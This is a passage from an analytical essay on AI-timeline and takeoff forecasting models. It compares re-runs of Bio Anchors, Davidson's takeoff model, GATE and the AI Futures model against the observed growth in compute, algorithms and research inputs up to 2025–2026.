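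This change also led her to favour shorter training horizons. Code is plentiful, and a model that writes and tests it doesn't need to master unfamiliar skills quickly, so she decided that the first transformative models could probably do without the compute-intensive training that had worried her in 2020. She had seen little evidence that such training had come to need less compute. She also gave significant weight to a new possibility, that scaling up language models to roughly the size of the brain would be enough, with an effective horizon of about one subjective second, compared with an average of about 32 for her original short-horizon anchor.

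One objection to the lower bar is that researchers' labour may not be what limits AI progress. A commenter pointed out that limited compute holds back even many small experiments, and holds back large ones much more. Ten times as many researchers sharing the same chips would not make progress ten times faster, so the ten years in Cotra's example would shrink to more than one year.

The lower bar also makes it hard to compare her two forecasts without first deciding which event counts. If AI automates most AI research in 2032 but the economy takes until 2040 to change, the 2022 forecast will look much better than the 2020 one, partly because it predicted an easier milestone.

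Other developments pushed Cotra toward later dates. One was DeepMind's 2022 finding that developers had been training their models on too little text. Gundlach and colleagues count this as a 3.7-fold saving in compute, which should bring transformative AI closer, but in Cotra's framework it moved the date later. Bio Anchors sets the size of the model by comparison with the brain, and the finding meant that a model of that size needs more data. Commenters pointed out that if the target were a given level of performance instead, the same finding would make the date earlier. So a forecaster who adds the 3.7x to algorithmic progress but leaves the data requirement at its 2020 value has implicitly switched from a fixed model size to a fixed level of performance.

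Three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Cotra also wrote that she was surprised companies had not done more with language models. She had expected that by 2022 there would be assistants that could write emails and do simple shopping, and coding tools that people found more exciting than the ones available.

Her timelines have shortened further since then. In a later exchange, she compared her dates with another researcher's, which implied that she gave about a 25% chance by 2028 and had a median of 2031 or 2032. These numbers don't directly replace her old ones, because the milestone was weaker than transformative AI as she defined it in 2020. Her original curve gave 5% by 2028 and about 10% by 2031 or 2032, so her probabilities are now roughly five times as high. In an October 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, she discussed what AI companies should do once AI is speeding up AI research,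 the milestone she had adopted in 2022.

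## Which errors moved the forecast dates most?

Forecasters can measure how far each error moved the date by re-running an old model with some inputs replaced by observed values. They replace these inputs one at a time, holding the others fixed, and then replace all of those inputs together. The separate shifts usually don't add up to the combined shift, because a lower training requirement saves less time when compute is growing quickly.

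John Crox updated Davidson's takeoff model in early 2025 and moved the date of full automation from 2040 to about 2030. At least half of that shift comes from his judgement about how much research AI could already do in 2024, and the rest from measured trends. Alexander relies on Crox's result in Astral Codex Ten.

### Faster growth in the takeoff model

Crox started from 2040, the date Davidson's best-guess settings give when developers can run a trained system for longer on each problem. He then changed the growth rates that apply before companies and governments "wake up" to AI's potential.

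| Yearly growth | Davidson's setting | Crox's setting |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's chips used for the largest training run | 55% | 150% |
| Share of the world economy spent on chips | 19% | 19% |
| Research inputs for software | 18%, plus population growth | 140% |
| Research inputs for hardware | 1% | 14% |

With 3% economic growth, Davidson's first two settings make physical compute grow about 1.9x a year. Adding modest gains in software and hardware brings growth in effective compute to about 2.5x a year. Crox wanted to match Epoch AI's trends of roughly 4x a year for physical compute and 3x for algorithms, or 12x combined. He did not change world chip spending because the AI boom had not yet led to much more chip production. For software, he kept Davidson's returns to research and raised the inputs until the model produced growth of 3x a year.

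His other change was to lower the training requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. The table gives the date of full automation for each combination.

| | Requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP | Requirement of 2 × 10³² FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute grows about 2.5x a year | 2040 | 2032 |
| Effective compute grows about 12x a year | late 2034 | late 2028 |

Faster growth alone moves the forecast date a little over five years earlier, and the lower requirement alone moves it eight. Together they move it about 11 years earlier. The lower requirement accounts for eight of those years if Crox changes it first, and for six if he changes it after the growth rates. Crox attributes about half of the total to the growth rates, which slightly overstates their effect.

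This large correction to growth brings full automation forward by only five years because the largest training run in Davidson's model can never use more than 10% of the world's chips. In orders of magnitude, 12x a year is 2.7 times as fast as 2.5x, and dividing the 18 years between the model's start in 2022 and 2040 by 2.7 would put full automation in 2029. With Davidson's settings, the largest run's share of chips reaches the 10% cap around 2029, after which physical compute grows only about 25% a year. If the share grows 2.5x a year, it reaches the cap in a little over three years, around 2025. Crox's faster growth in training compute therefore mostly makes the model reach the cap sooner, and most of the later benefit has to come from algorithms.

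Even with both changes, the largest training run in the re-run grows by only about five orders of magnitude between 2022 and 2028. That is roughly 7x a year, which is also slower than the re-run's headline rate. Crox says he chose conservative settings, and forcing the model to grow 12x every year would give an earlier date.

### How Crox lowered the training requirement

Davidson took his compute requirement from Bio Anchors and raised it by an order of magnitude. Crox instead worked upwards from what AI could do in 2024. He needed three numbers: the share of tasks that AI could automate, the effective compute of the systems that could automate them, and the distance from there to full automation.

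He guessed that systems such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, with a plausible range of 1% to 10%. He cited METR tests from 2024 in which the best systems scored about as well as human researchers who had four hours, though people improved much more when given longer. He also cited interviews in which AI researchers expected early automation to come mainly from software engineering. As a rough check, he argued that if AI could automate 1% of these tasks, researchers earning $500,000 a year should be willing to pay something like $500 a month for AI tools, and he thought they would pay more.

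None of this evidence measures the share of tasks that AI had automated. Test problems have clear scores, unlike many real tasks, and a researcher may pay for a tool that makes a task easier without automating it. METR's 2025 trial, in which experienced developers worked more slowly with AI, suggests that the share could have been close to zero for some kinds of work.

Crox estimated effective compute starting from Llama 3.1 405B, because Meta had published its size and the size of its training data. These give about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of physical compute, or about 5 × 10²⁶ effective FLOP after including algorithmic progress of 3x a year since 2022. He then guessed the sizes of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 from the prices that Anthropic and OpenAI charged, which put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at the same level as Llama and o1 at 10²⁷. He used 10²⁷ for the calculation.

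The distance comes from Davidson, who estimated two orders of magnitude between AI that can automate 1% of tasks and AI that can automate 20%, followed by the effective FLOP gap of four orders to reach 100%. A system at 2.5% has already covered about 0.7 of those six orders, which leaves 5.3:

$$10^{27} \times 10^{5.3} \approx 2 \times 10^{32} \text{ FLOP}$$

The next table shows how the requirement changes with the share and the distance. Crox gives the values for a 1% share at distances of six and eight orders of magnitude, and for a 2.5% share at six. The other values are interpolations, which assume that each doubling of the share, up to 20%, requires multiplying compute by the same factor.

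| Share of AI research automated in 2024 | 4.5 orders from 1% to 100% | 6 orders | 8 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 × 10³¹ | 10³³ | 10³⁵ |
| 2.5% | 10³¹ | 2 × 10³² | 1.5 × 10³⁴ |
| 10% | 2 × 10³⁰ | 3 × 10³¹ | 9 × 10³² |

Raising the share automated in 2024 from 1% to 10% lowers the requirement by about 1.5 orders of magnitude. That is less than a year and a half of growth at 12x a year, so Crox has good reason to call his date fairly robust to the share. The distance is much less certain, and an error in it changes the requirement by almost as many orders of magnitude. Davidson considered anything from one to eight orders plausible for the effective FLOP gap alone. With 2.5% automated in 2024, that range puts the requirement between about 2 × 10²⁹ and 2 × 10³⁶ FLOP, and the upper end is higher than the requirement Crox was correcting.

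The gap also affects the date by changing when AI begins to help with research. Davidson explains in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) that if the requirement stays fixed, a smaller gap delays this help and therefore delays full automation. In his model, a takeoff that is two years shorter delays full automation by three years. In Crox's method, a smaller gap also lowers the requirement, which makes the date earlier. The same error can therefore move the date in either direction, depending on whether the forecaster starts from the requirement or from present-day automation.

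Crox also measured the share in AI research but used it to set the requirement for the whole economy. In Davidson's model, AI can automate 20% of AI research tasks when it can automate only 6% of tasks in the economy. By that ratio, 2.5% of AI research corresponds to about 0.75% of the economy, and the requirement rises roughly sixfold, to a little over 10³³ FLOP. The correction is small compared with the uncertainty in the gap. The 0.75% figure also fits better with Davidson's view in 2023 that AI, which then had an economic impact of less than $100 billion a year, probably couldn't readily automate even 1% of tasks.

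The lower requirement implies that AI was close to automating 20% of tasks in 2025, which the evidence on firms' output makes unlikely. With a requirement of 2 × 10³² FLOP and a gap of four orders of magnitude, the 20% level is 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Grok 4 used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is equivalent to 1.4 × 10²⁸ once three years of algorithmic progress at 3x a year are included. Crox noticed that his run put 2025 systems at about 20% of AI research tasks and called this an artefact of the curve Davidson used to relate compute to automation. He may be right, but a requirement that was too low would have the same effect.

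### Where the 2030 date comes from

Crox's date of 2030 is the average of three scenarios that he worked out in spreadsheets. No single run of the takeoff model produced that date, and his combined re-run gives late 2028.

| Scenario | Share automated in 2024 | Distance from 1% to 100% | Growth in compute and algorithms | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 10% | 4.5 orders | Continues at current rates | 2026 |
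| Central | 2.5% | 6 orders | Slows moderately | 2027 to 2028 |
| Conservative | 1% | 8 orders | Slows to 1.5x a year for each | 2035 |

The spreadsheets let him slow the growth of compute as training runs become expensive, which he found hard to do precisely in the interactive model. But they leave out most of Davidson's feedback, and AI speeds up research only in roughly the last year before full automation. He described the conservative scenario as an AI winter, with so little investment that the data centres for training the AI of 2035 would cost only about $15 billion. The average depends heavily on how pessimistic he made that scenario, and he did not assign probabilities to the three scenarios.

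Crox recalculated Davidson's model with Epoch AI's numbers and got AGI in late 2034. To get 2030 or earlier, he also had to cut the training requirement by a factor of 5,000, which he called the more debatable of his two changes. Alexander attributes the 2030 date to Epoch AI's numbers.

This matters for Alexander's wider argument because he thinks averaging the anchors may have brought Cotra close to the true compute requirement. If it did, Davidson's requirement was also roughly right, and Crox's cut was a mistake. Accepting this re-run's 2030 date means accepting that the anchors were centred hundreds of times too high.

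### A simple re-run of Bio Anchors

Alexander also claims that correcting only Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress would have brought her forecast "very close". A short calculation can test this for a requirement near the middle of her distribution.

The calculation uses a threshold of 10³⁵ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, an order of magnitude below Davidson's figure. It starts with a $1 billion run in 2025 that uses 4 × 10²⁶ physical FLOP, Cotra's figure for that year. Spending then doubles every two years up to $300 billion, about 1% of US GDP, and the price of computation halves every two and a half years. Algorithmic efficiency doubles every two and a half years from 2020, up to a gain of 1,000x, Cotra's ceiling for the medium-horizon anchor. With these inputs, the largest run reaches 10³⁵ effective FLOP in 2049, close to Cotra's published median.

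The first correction raises algorithmic progress to 3x a year, starting in 2020. The second makes spending grow faster after 2025, which raises the growth of physical compute to 3.6x a year until spending reaches its ceiling.

| Correction | Both ceilings kept | Ceiling on algorithms removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2049 | 2047 |
| Algorithmic progress only | 2049 | 2033 |
| Compute growth only | 2049 | 2047 |
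| Both | 2049 | 2031 |

With Cotra's ceilings, neither correction changes the date. In every version, spending and algorithms both reach their limits well before 2049. The largest training run is then still too small by a factor of about 830, and only cheaper hardware can close the gap. At Cotra's rate of hardware improvement, that takes 24 years from 2025, no matter how quickly spending and algorithms reached their limits.

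Alexander's claim holds if correcting algorithmic progress means removing the ceiling on it as well as changing its rate. The date then moves from 2047 to 2033, and faster growth in compute brings it forward by only two more years. The training run in 2033 would cost about $16 billion, which is not extravagant, but algorithms would have to become about 1.6 million times more efficient between 2020 and 2033, including a gain of about 7,000 times after 2025. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of AI automation, caps the gain after 2025 at 10,000 times by default. Its documentation describes this limit as highly speculative and gives a range of 50 to 100 million times.

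Faster growth in compute does not change the forecast date by itself. Spending reaches its $300 billion limit in 2030 instead of 2041, but the two forecasts are the same once both have reached it. Without the limit, this correction would bring the date forward to around 2037, but the training run would cost about $100 trillion, close to the output of the entire world economy. When the correction for algorithms also applies, the higher spending does bring the date forward, because better algorithms have almost closed the remaining gap in compute by the time spending reaches the limit.

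The result depends more on the rate of algorithmic progress than on the compute requirement. At 2.1x a year, the lower rate that Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest, correcting algorithms alone gives 2036 and correcting both gives 2035. *GATE* takes 10³⁶·⁵ FLOP as a rough central estimate from Cotra, about 30 times the requirement used here. With that requirement, progress of 3x a year gives 2035 for algorithms alone and 2033 for both. A 30-fold error in the requirement therefore moves the date by about two years at the corrected rates, compared with almost four years at the rates Cotra assumed after 2025, even before her ceilings slow growth further.

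### What a full distribution would change

Cotra's distribution also includes requirements well below 10³⁵ FLOP. Developers could meet these before the ceilings take effect, so the two corrections would raise the early probabilities even if a forecaster kept both ceilings and the median didn't change. With both corrections and no ceiling on algorithms, a developer could afford about 10³² effective FLOP in 2028. That is the median of the short-horizon anchor, and it implies a probability of at least 12% for that year, compared with about 5% on Cotra's original curve.

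The later probabilities would move less because the long-horizon and evolution anchors lie many orders of magnitude above 10³⁵ FLOP. If spending stops growing at its ceiling and algorithmic progress eventually slows, some of those requirements would stay out of reach for decades. The corrected curve would therefore rise steeply in the late 2020s and early 2030s and then flatten.

Epoch AI's Direct Approach model has a long tail of late dates. It doesn't simply repeat Cotra's forecast, because it estimates the compute requirement from scaling laws instead of the brain. It draws the requirement, the growth rates and the limits on growth from probability distributions. Its median date is 2029, four years after its 10% date of 2025 and 55 years before its 90% date of 2084. A limit on spending or algorithmic progress has little effect in draws where the requirement is low, but it can cause a very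 long delay when the requirement is high. Crox's average of three scenarios can't show such a tail, since his latest date is 2035.

### Other updated models

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, summarised the earlier compute-based models when it released its own. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) gives 2050 as the median of Bio Anchors and 2034 as the date from GATE with its median parameters. It gives 2040 as the original date from the takeoff model, and medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s after that model is updated for faster growth in compute and algorithms.

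The takeoff model's range is closer to the result of Crox's combined re-run than to that of his re-run of growth alone, which gives late 2034. By assuming somewhat faster growth than Crox did, a forecaster could reach the early 2030s without lowering the requirement, but reaching the late 2020s that way is much harder. The summary's explanation, like Alexander's, leaves out the requirement.

*GATE*'s date of 2034 may not be independent support for an early date with a high requirement, because it takes its requirement of 10³⁶·⁵ FLOP, about the size of Cotra's, from an earlier report. That report used the algorithms of 2020, but GATE counts effective compute relative to those of 2025, so its requirement is stricter than it appears. Converting the figure would have lowered it by a factor of about 40 to 240, depending on the estimate of algorithmic progress over those five years. GATE also starts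 from a largest training run of only 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of Grok 4's.

To cover the 10.8 orders of magnitude between that run and the requirement by 2034, effective compute has to grow about 16x a year, faster than any trend in Crox's re-run. GATE can reach this rate because it calculates what an ideal planner would invest to maximise the world's consumption over time, rather than forecasting what companies will spend. With the default settings, the planner immediately devotes about 20% of world output, or nearly $20 trillion a year, to AI development, which Epoch AI acknowledges is unrealistic. Actual spending on computing for AI was around $200 billion in 2024, by GATE's estimate.

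Epoch AI warns that GATE's results depend on its assumptions and are not the organisation's forecasts, and that its quantitative predictions are much less reliable than its qualitative ones. GATE's date of 2034 is only a year later than the date from the simple re-run of Bio Anchors with the same requirement and both corrections. But GATE's date relies on about a hundred times today's investment, while the re-run's relies mostly on algorithms continuing to improve 3x a year.

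## What do the errors reveal about the parameters that set takeoff speed?

A model can get the date of full automation badly wrong and still be right about takeoff speed. Davidson measured takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. The date depends on how much effective compute separates today's AI from full automation. Takeoff speed depends only on the last part of that distance (the effective FLOP gap) and on how fast effective compute grows while developers cross it.

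In Crox's re-run, for example, full automation arrives about 11 years earlier, but takeoff shortens only from about four years (2036 to 2040) to between two and three (2026 to late 2028). He left the gap at four orders of magnitude and kept Davidson's account of how AI speeds up research.

Davidson was very unsure how long takeoff would last, even before anyone corrected his inputs. It lasted less than 0.8 years in 10% of his random draws and more than 12.5 years in another 10%. In his report for Open Philanthropy, he separately guessed that after full automation AI would go from human level to far beyond it in less than a year, because AI would multiply research on software more than tenfold and software was "already doubling roughly once per year". That rate is fairly close to later estimates of 3x a year, or a doubling every seven and a half months, but his simulation of the years before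 full automation uses a doubling time of two and a half years.

### Two ways to fit the same past

In the takeoff model, research input and the returns to software research together determine how fast software improves. When both grow steadily,

$$\text{yearly growth in software efficiency} = (\text{yearly growth in research input})^{\,r}$$

where growth is a multiple, such as 1.2x, and *r* is the returns. Davidson had inputs growing about 18% to 20% a year before companies and governments "wake up", and returns of 1.25. That gives about 1.25x a year.

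If software efficiency actually grew 3x a year, then the estimate of returns (1.25), the estimate of input growth (about 1.2x a year), or both were wrong. Crox kept the returns at 1.25 and raised input growth to 2.4x a year, since 2.4 to the power 1.25 is about 3. He could also have kept input growth near 1.2x and raised the returns to about 6, since 1.2 to the power 6 is about 3. The growth rate of software can't show which is right, because both settings reproduce it.

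The two settings give different results as soon as research input stops following its old trend. Suppose AI lets a developer do ten times as much research as usual for one year. Davidson's returns apply to the cumulative total of research, so the effect depends on how large that total already is. If input has been growing 2.4x a year, as in Crox's settings, most of the research is recent. The total equals only 1.1 years of work at the current pace, and the year of faster research multiplies it by 9.8. If input has been growing 1.2x a year, the total equals 5.5 years of work and is multiplied by only 2.8, but the returns are much higher. Software improves about 17x with Crox's settings and about 500x with the slower input growth and returns of 6, compared with 3x in a normal year.

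The settings also give different forecasts of software progress if hiring growth slows. Laboratories can't keep hiring at more than double the previous year's pace for long. If human research input eventually grew only 1.2x a year and AI did nothing to replace it, software progress would fall towards 1.25x a year with Crox's settings but continue at 3x with returns of 6.

The largest disagreement is about what happens once AI does all the research. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. With returns above one, those researchers produce the next doubling sooner than the last, even if nobody adds a chip. But research also needs chips for experiments, so doubling the number of AI researchers may not double research input. If it raises research input by a factor of 2 to the power *s*, progress speeds up only when

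$$s \times r > 1$$

The table shows how long software takes to become about 1,000 times more efficient (ten doublings), as a multiple of the time the first doubling takes. It assumes that the number of chips is fixed and that doubling research input doubles the speed of progress at any given moment. It includes returns of 2 because 6x progress a year, the central estimate from 38 benchmarks, implies that value if inputs grew 2.4x a year.

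| Returns | Twice the AI researchers, twice the research input (*s* = 1) | Twice the AI researchers, 1.4 times the research input (*s* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 5.8 | 30 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 6 | 2.3 | 4.4 |

Without a shortage of chips for experiments, progress speeds up in all three cases, and the times differ by a factor of 2.5. With the shortage, each doubling takes longer than the last if the returns are 1.25, the same time if they are 2, and less time if they are 6. So two models with the same past can give different predictions about whether better software is enough to keep a takeoff going.

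### How fast did research inputs grow?

The right figure depends on whose research is included. *GATE* cites a count of around 20,000 people who published machine-learning papers in 2019, and assumes there are 50,000 AI researchers today. That is growth of about 1.2x a year, close to Davidson's setting, although the 50,000 is a rough guess.

Staff at the leading companies grew much faster. Tom Cunningham and colleagues collect the available estimates in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Epoch AI estimates that total staff at frontier developers grew around 2x to 3x a year from 2023 to 2025, and Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu found the same range for OpenAI and Anthropic from 2022 to 2024. These figures include people who don't do research, and they don't cover 2020 or 2021. They may also overstate the growth that matters, because companies hired some of these people away from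 universities and other firms where they already worked on AI. But a count of everyone who publishes a paper includes many people whose work has little to do with frontier models.

Researchers are one input to progress, and compute for experiments is another. OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 on experiments and other training that did not go directly into a released model. Nobody has published figures for experiment compute over time, but the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3x a year. To combine the inputs, Cunningham and colleagues weight each one's growth by its share of spending. They reason that a company trying to get the most from its budget would spend more on whichever input adds most to progress, so its spending shares reflect how much it thinks each one matters.

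Researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing a model, according to an older Epoch AI estimate. If we use that share as a rough weight for researchers and give the other two thirds to compute growing 3.3x a year, total input grows as follows.

| Growth in researchers | Growth in total research input |
|---|---|
| 1.2x a year (whole field) | 2.4x a year |
| 2x a year (frontier staff, low) | 2.8x a year |
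| 3x a year (frontier staff, high) | 3.2x a year |

Even with the slowest-growing count of researchers, the calculation gives the same 2.4x that Crox chose without counting any inputs. For total input to have grown only 1.2x a year, experiments would have to contribute almost nothing to algorithmic progress, which is hard to believe when companies spend so much on them. The weights come from model development costs and may not fit research as a whole, but changing them moderately does not bring the total near 1.2x. Returns of 6 are therefore unlikely.

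This also explains how Davidson's estimate of returns could hold up when both numbers behind it were wrong. He divided the growth rate of software by an estimate of growth in research spending that he called "shaky". On a logarithmic scale, software progress of 3x a year is about four times the rate he used, and input growth of 2.4x a year is four to five times the rate he used. Correcting only the software rate would raise the returns to about 6, and correcting only the input rate would lower them to about 0.3, but correcting both leaves them close to 1.25. Cotra's errors in spending and hardware prices offset each other in a similar way, which left her with a good forecast of training compute.

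The model's hardware parameters needed less correction. Davidson estimated that cumulative spending on hardware research was growing about 5% a year, and that each doubling of that spending would double price-performance five times. Together, these estimates imply that price-performance improves about 1.28x a year, which is inside the interval around Epoch AI's measured 1.35x.

### Returns in current models

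The next table shows the returns implied by each combination of software growth and input growth, calculated by dividing the first by the second (both as logarithms). The 10x row uses a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI that includes post-training, and the other rates come from the studies of algorithmic progress discussed earlier.

| Software progress | Inputs grow 1.2x a year | Inputs grow 2.4x | Inputs grow 3x |
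|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1x a year | 4.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 3x | 6.0 | 1.25 | 1.0 |
| 6x | 9.8 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 10x | 12.6 | 2.6 | 2.1 |

Without the unlikely 1.2x column, the returns range from 0.7 to 2.6. This range includes 1, the point at which AI research could sustain itself if chips for experiments were no obstacle. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the rate of software progress, which researchers have measured more often than input growth but still don't agree on.

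Cunningham and colleagues use the 3x row and the 3x column, which gives returns of one. They warn that dividing one growth rate by the other is valid only if software progress has been steady. If companies had recently started to expand research faster, the cumulative total would be growing more slowly than current research input, and the division would give returns that are too low. For example, suppose input growth jumped from 1.2x to 2.4x a year. Three years later the cumulative total would be growing only 2x a year, so software progress of 3x would imply returns of 1.6, not the 1.25 that the division gives.

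GATE's returns to software research come from a 2024 survey of methods by Ege Erdil and colleagues, which found values around 1.25 for several kinds of software, including computer vision and chess programs. The chess program Stockfish had by far the best data. Those values are returns to researchers' work, but the input in GATE is money. Epoch AI assumes that 1% more spending buys about 0.35% more research, which lowers the returns to spending to about 0.44. (A table in the documentation lists a smaller exponent that would make them 0.2, but the rest of the calibration does not use it.) At 0.44, research spending would have to grow about 5x a year to keep software improving at 2x a year, the rate at which the simulation starts. Two models with returns of 1.25 to research can therefore behave quite differently if the input is researchers' work in one and money in the other.

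Epoch AI also adjusts the productivity of research in GATE so that the simulation starts at the current rate of progress. This can be done for any value of the returns, so matching current progress is no evidence that the chosen value is right. The returns affect the rate of progress only as research input and software move away from their starting levels.

Davidson returned to the question with Tom Houlden in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), which models AI improving its own software without additional compute. According to the summary in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, they rely mainly on trends in how efficiently AI systems reach a given level of performance to judge whether progress would speed up. Faster measured progress since 2020 raises the returns to research inferred from these trends, while faster growth in research inputs lowers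 them. Updating only the efficiency trend will therefore make an explosion look more likely than the record justifies. The AI Futures Project adds that its own model can include growth in a developer's compute during takeoff, which Davidson and Houlden's model omits.

### What the record says about the other parameters

The record puts an upper limit on the effective FLOP gap, but the limit depends on the training requirement. In 2023 Davidson guessed that 10²⁷ effective FLOP would not be enough for AI to readily automate 20% of tasks, and he seems to have been right. Grok 4 used the equivalent of 2 × 10²⁸ to 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, depending on the rate of algorithmic progress, and AI was probably still below the 20% level at the end of 2025. If full automation requires 10³⁶ FLOP, the gap can be at most seven to eight orders of magnitude, down from nine. With Crox's much lower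 requirement, it can be at most about four. The gap could still be small if the 20% level is far away.

Learning more from the small share of tasks that AI had automated by 2025 would require a reliable curve relating compute to automation below 20%, and Davidson chose his curve for convenience. His code places every level of automation at a fixed proportion of the gap between the requirements for 20% and full automation. With his best guesses, 5% automation requires about 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP and 20% requires 10³². If a user raises the requirement for full automation to 10³⁹ and widens the gap to seven orders of magnitude, the 20% level stays the same, but the 5% level falls to about 3 × 10²⁹. Raising the compute requirement for the hardest tasks therefore lowers it for the easiest ones. A critic who ran the model with these settings found that the "wake-up" came about two and a half years earlier,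 which would then bring forward the surge in investment.

GATE instead sets the gap at a little over half the distance, on a log scale, between the largest existing training run and the requirement. With its default starting run, the gap is 5.6 to 5.9 orders of magnitude. Replacing that run with Grok 4, which is ten times larger, would shrink the gap by about half an order of magnitude, even though the size of Grok 4 is no evidence of how much harder the last tasks are than the first ones.

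Davidson's assumptions about investment after the wake-up have hardly been tested, since it is unclear whether AI had reached the 6% level that triggers the wake-up. But one of them is too low. Davidson expected the human labour going into software research to grow about 25% a year after the wake-up, and frontier developers were already doubling or tripling their staff each year before it. A forecaster who corrects only the earlier growth rate would be predicting that hiring slows just when everyone realises what AI is worth.

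Developers also have more room to concentrate chips on a single training run than in Crox's re-run, where the largest run reaches the cap of 10% of the world's AI compute around 2025. GATE cites a 2023 estimate that all the AI hardware in the world could perform at most 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in a year. Grok 4 used about 0.2% of that. Real chips fall well short of their maximum speed, so the true share was probably a few times higher, but the world's stock of chips has also grown since 2023. At 0.2%, a developer could increase the largest run about 50-fold before reaching the cap, which would cost roughly $25 billion at Grok 4's price per FLOP. Davidson considered this one of the main routes to a very fast takeoff. If the gap is only two orders of magnitude, a 50-fold increase would cover most of it without better chips or algorithms. Faster growth in spending on new chips matters less. Crox found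 that raising that growth rate from 19% to 40% a year after the wake-up shortened takeoff by only about four months.

The hardest parameter to learn from the past is how far extra AI labour can make up for a shortage of compute. Davidson's estimate for hardware, which he called a "wild guess", was that unlimited AI researchers with no additional equipment would speed up research about 100-fold. In software, developers expanded staff and compute at similar rates, so there is no period in which only one of them grew. Whitfill and Wu tried to get around this by looking at how companies responded to changes in the relative cost of researchers and compute, but their results were inconclusive.

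| Parameter | Davidson's setting | Record to 2025 | Does the record constrain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in software research input | About 1.2x a year | Probably 2.4x to 3x a year | Directly, though roughly |
| Returns to software research | 1.25 | 0.7 to 2.6, for inputs growing 2.4x to 3x | Only jointly with input growth |
| Effective FLOP gap | 4 orders of magnitude | At most 7 to 8 orders with his requirement | Only jointly with the training requirement |
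| Training requirement | 10³⁶ FLOP | Above what Grok 4 used | Directly from below; otherwise only jointly with the gap |
| Investment after the wake-up | Largest run's share of chips triples each year; software research grows 25% | Staff already growing faster than 25% | Hardly at all |
| How far AI labour can replace compute | Limited by experiment compute | Staff and compute grew together | Hardly at all |

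The parameters in the last two rows have little effect on the forecast until AI is doing a substantial part of the research, so a model can fit the years up to 2025 well with almost any values for these parameters.

### Measuring the feedback from AI to research

The AI Futures Project avoids some of these problems by starting from benchmarks. To estimate the effective compute needed for AI to replace a company's entire coding staff, it guesses the time horizon required and extrapolates METR's measurements to that point. The extrapolation allows each doubling of the horizon to be easier than the last, on the argument that an AI able to outperform people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. METR's measurements therefore help set the early part of the forecast.

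The errors are much less useful for estimating takeoff speed. Once AI has automated coding, the main driver in the AI Futures model is research taste, which means skill in choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Better taste produces more progress per experiment, so it can partly make up for a shortage of compute. Whether software progress keeps accelerating depends on whether AI's taste improves faster than useful ideas become harder to find. The closest thing to a measurement is Anthropic's comparison of its models' research decisions with those of human researchers. Its 2025 models did better than the humans 50% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. This is one company's assessment of its own models, and it compares individual decisions without measuring how much they speed up research.

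The project's developers say that many of their parameter values are intuitive guesses, so the results vary widely. With the settings of Eli Lifland, one of the developers, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence within a year in 26% of simulations and within three years in 43%. He then used his judgement to raise these figures to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. The developers also changed how they modelled AI's contribution to research before full automation, and such modelling improvements changed their forecasts more than the new data did.

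Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the whole feedback loop instead of modelling its parts. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points on this scale. If each point raises a company's research input by about 15%, then 4.5 points roughly double it. With returns of one, doubling research input doubles software efficiency, which doubles effective compute again, so the loop sustains itself.

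Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineering at all. Anthropic's engineers later reported that a newer model made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9% per point, below the threshold of 15%. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is not yet sustaining itself, though they think the gain per point is rising.

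That conclusion depends on the returns. The threshold is inversely proportional to them, so it falls to about 12% with returns of 1.25, 8% with returns of 2 and 3% with returns of 6. If software progress has been 6x a year and inputs grew 2.4x, a 9% gain per point would already be enough. But the 9% is almost certainly too high, because it relies on engineers' reports of their own productivity, which METR's trial showed can be far from the truth, and because engineers' labour is only part of the research input. If the real gain was twofold, it comes to about 4% per point, and the loop would sustain itself only with returns above about 3.6.

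A different calculation in the same work avoids self-reports. It estimates that one more point on the index is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more copies of an AI researcher. Multiplying that percentage by the share of research spending that goes to running AI gives the effect on total research input. To reach the 15% threshold, companies would have to spend at least half of their research budgets on running AI researchers under the 30% estimate, and all of it under the 15% estimate. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, but it did not report the share itself, which could have risen from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%.

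## Have the recalibrated models predicted better?

An old model corrected with new data will almost certainly fit that data, so the corrected model needs to be tested on events after its publication. Two forecasts from the first half of 2025 are now old enough to test this way. The first is Crox's update of the takeoff model. The second is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario in which AI reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027.

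The newer forecasts have predicted growth in compute better than Davidson's original settings did. AI capabilities have advanced somewhat more slowly than *AI 2027* predicted, whereas effective compute grew much faster than Cotra and Davidson assumed. No outcome so far shows which model's date for full automation is better.

### Crox's three scenarios

Crox attached predictions to each of his scenarios, and some of them have come due.

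| Scenario | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Central | Frontier companies' revenue grows 3x to 10x in 2025 | Right, at about 4x |
| Central | Anthropic probably reaches its ASL-3 safety level by the end of 2025 | Right |
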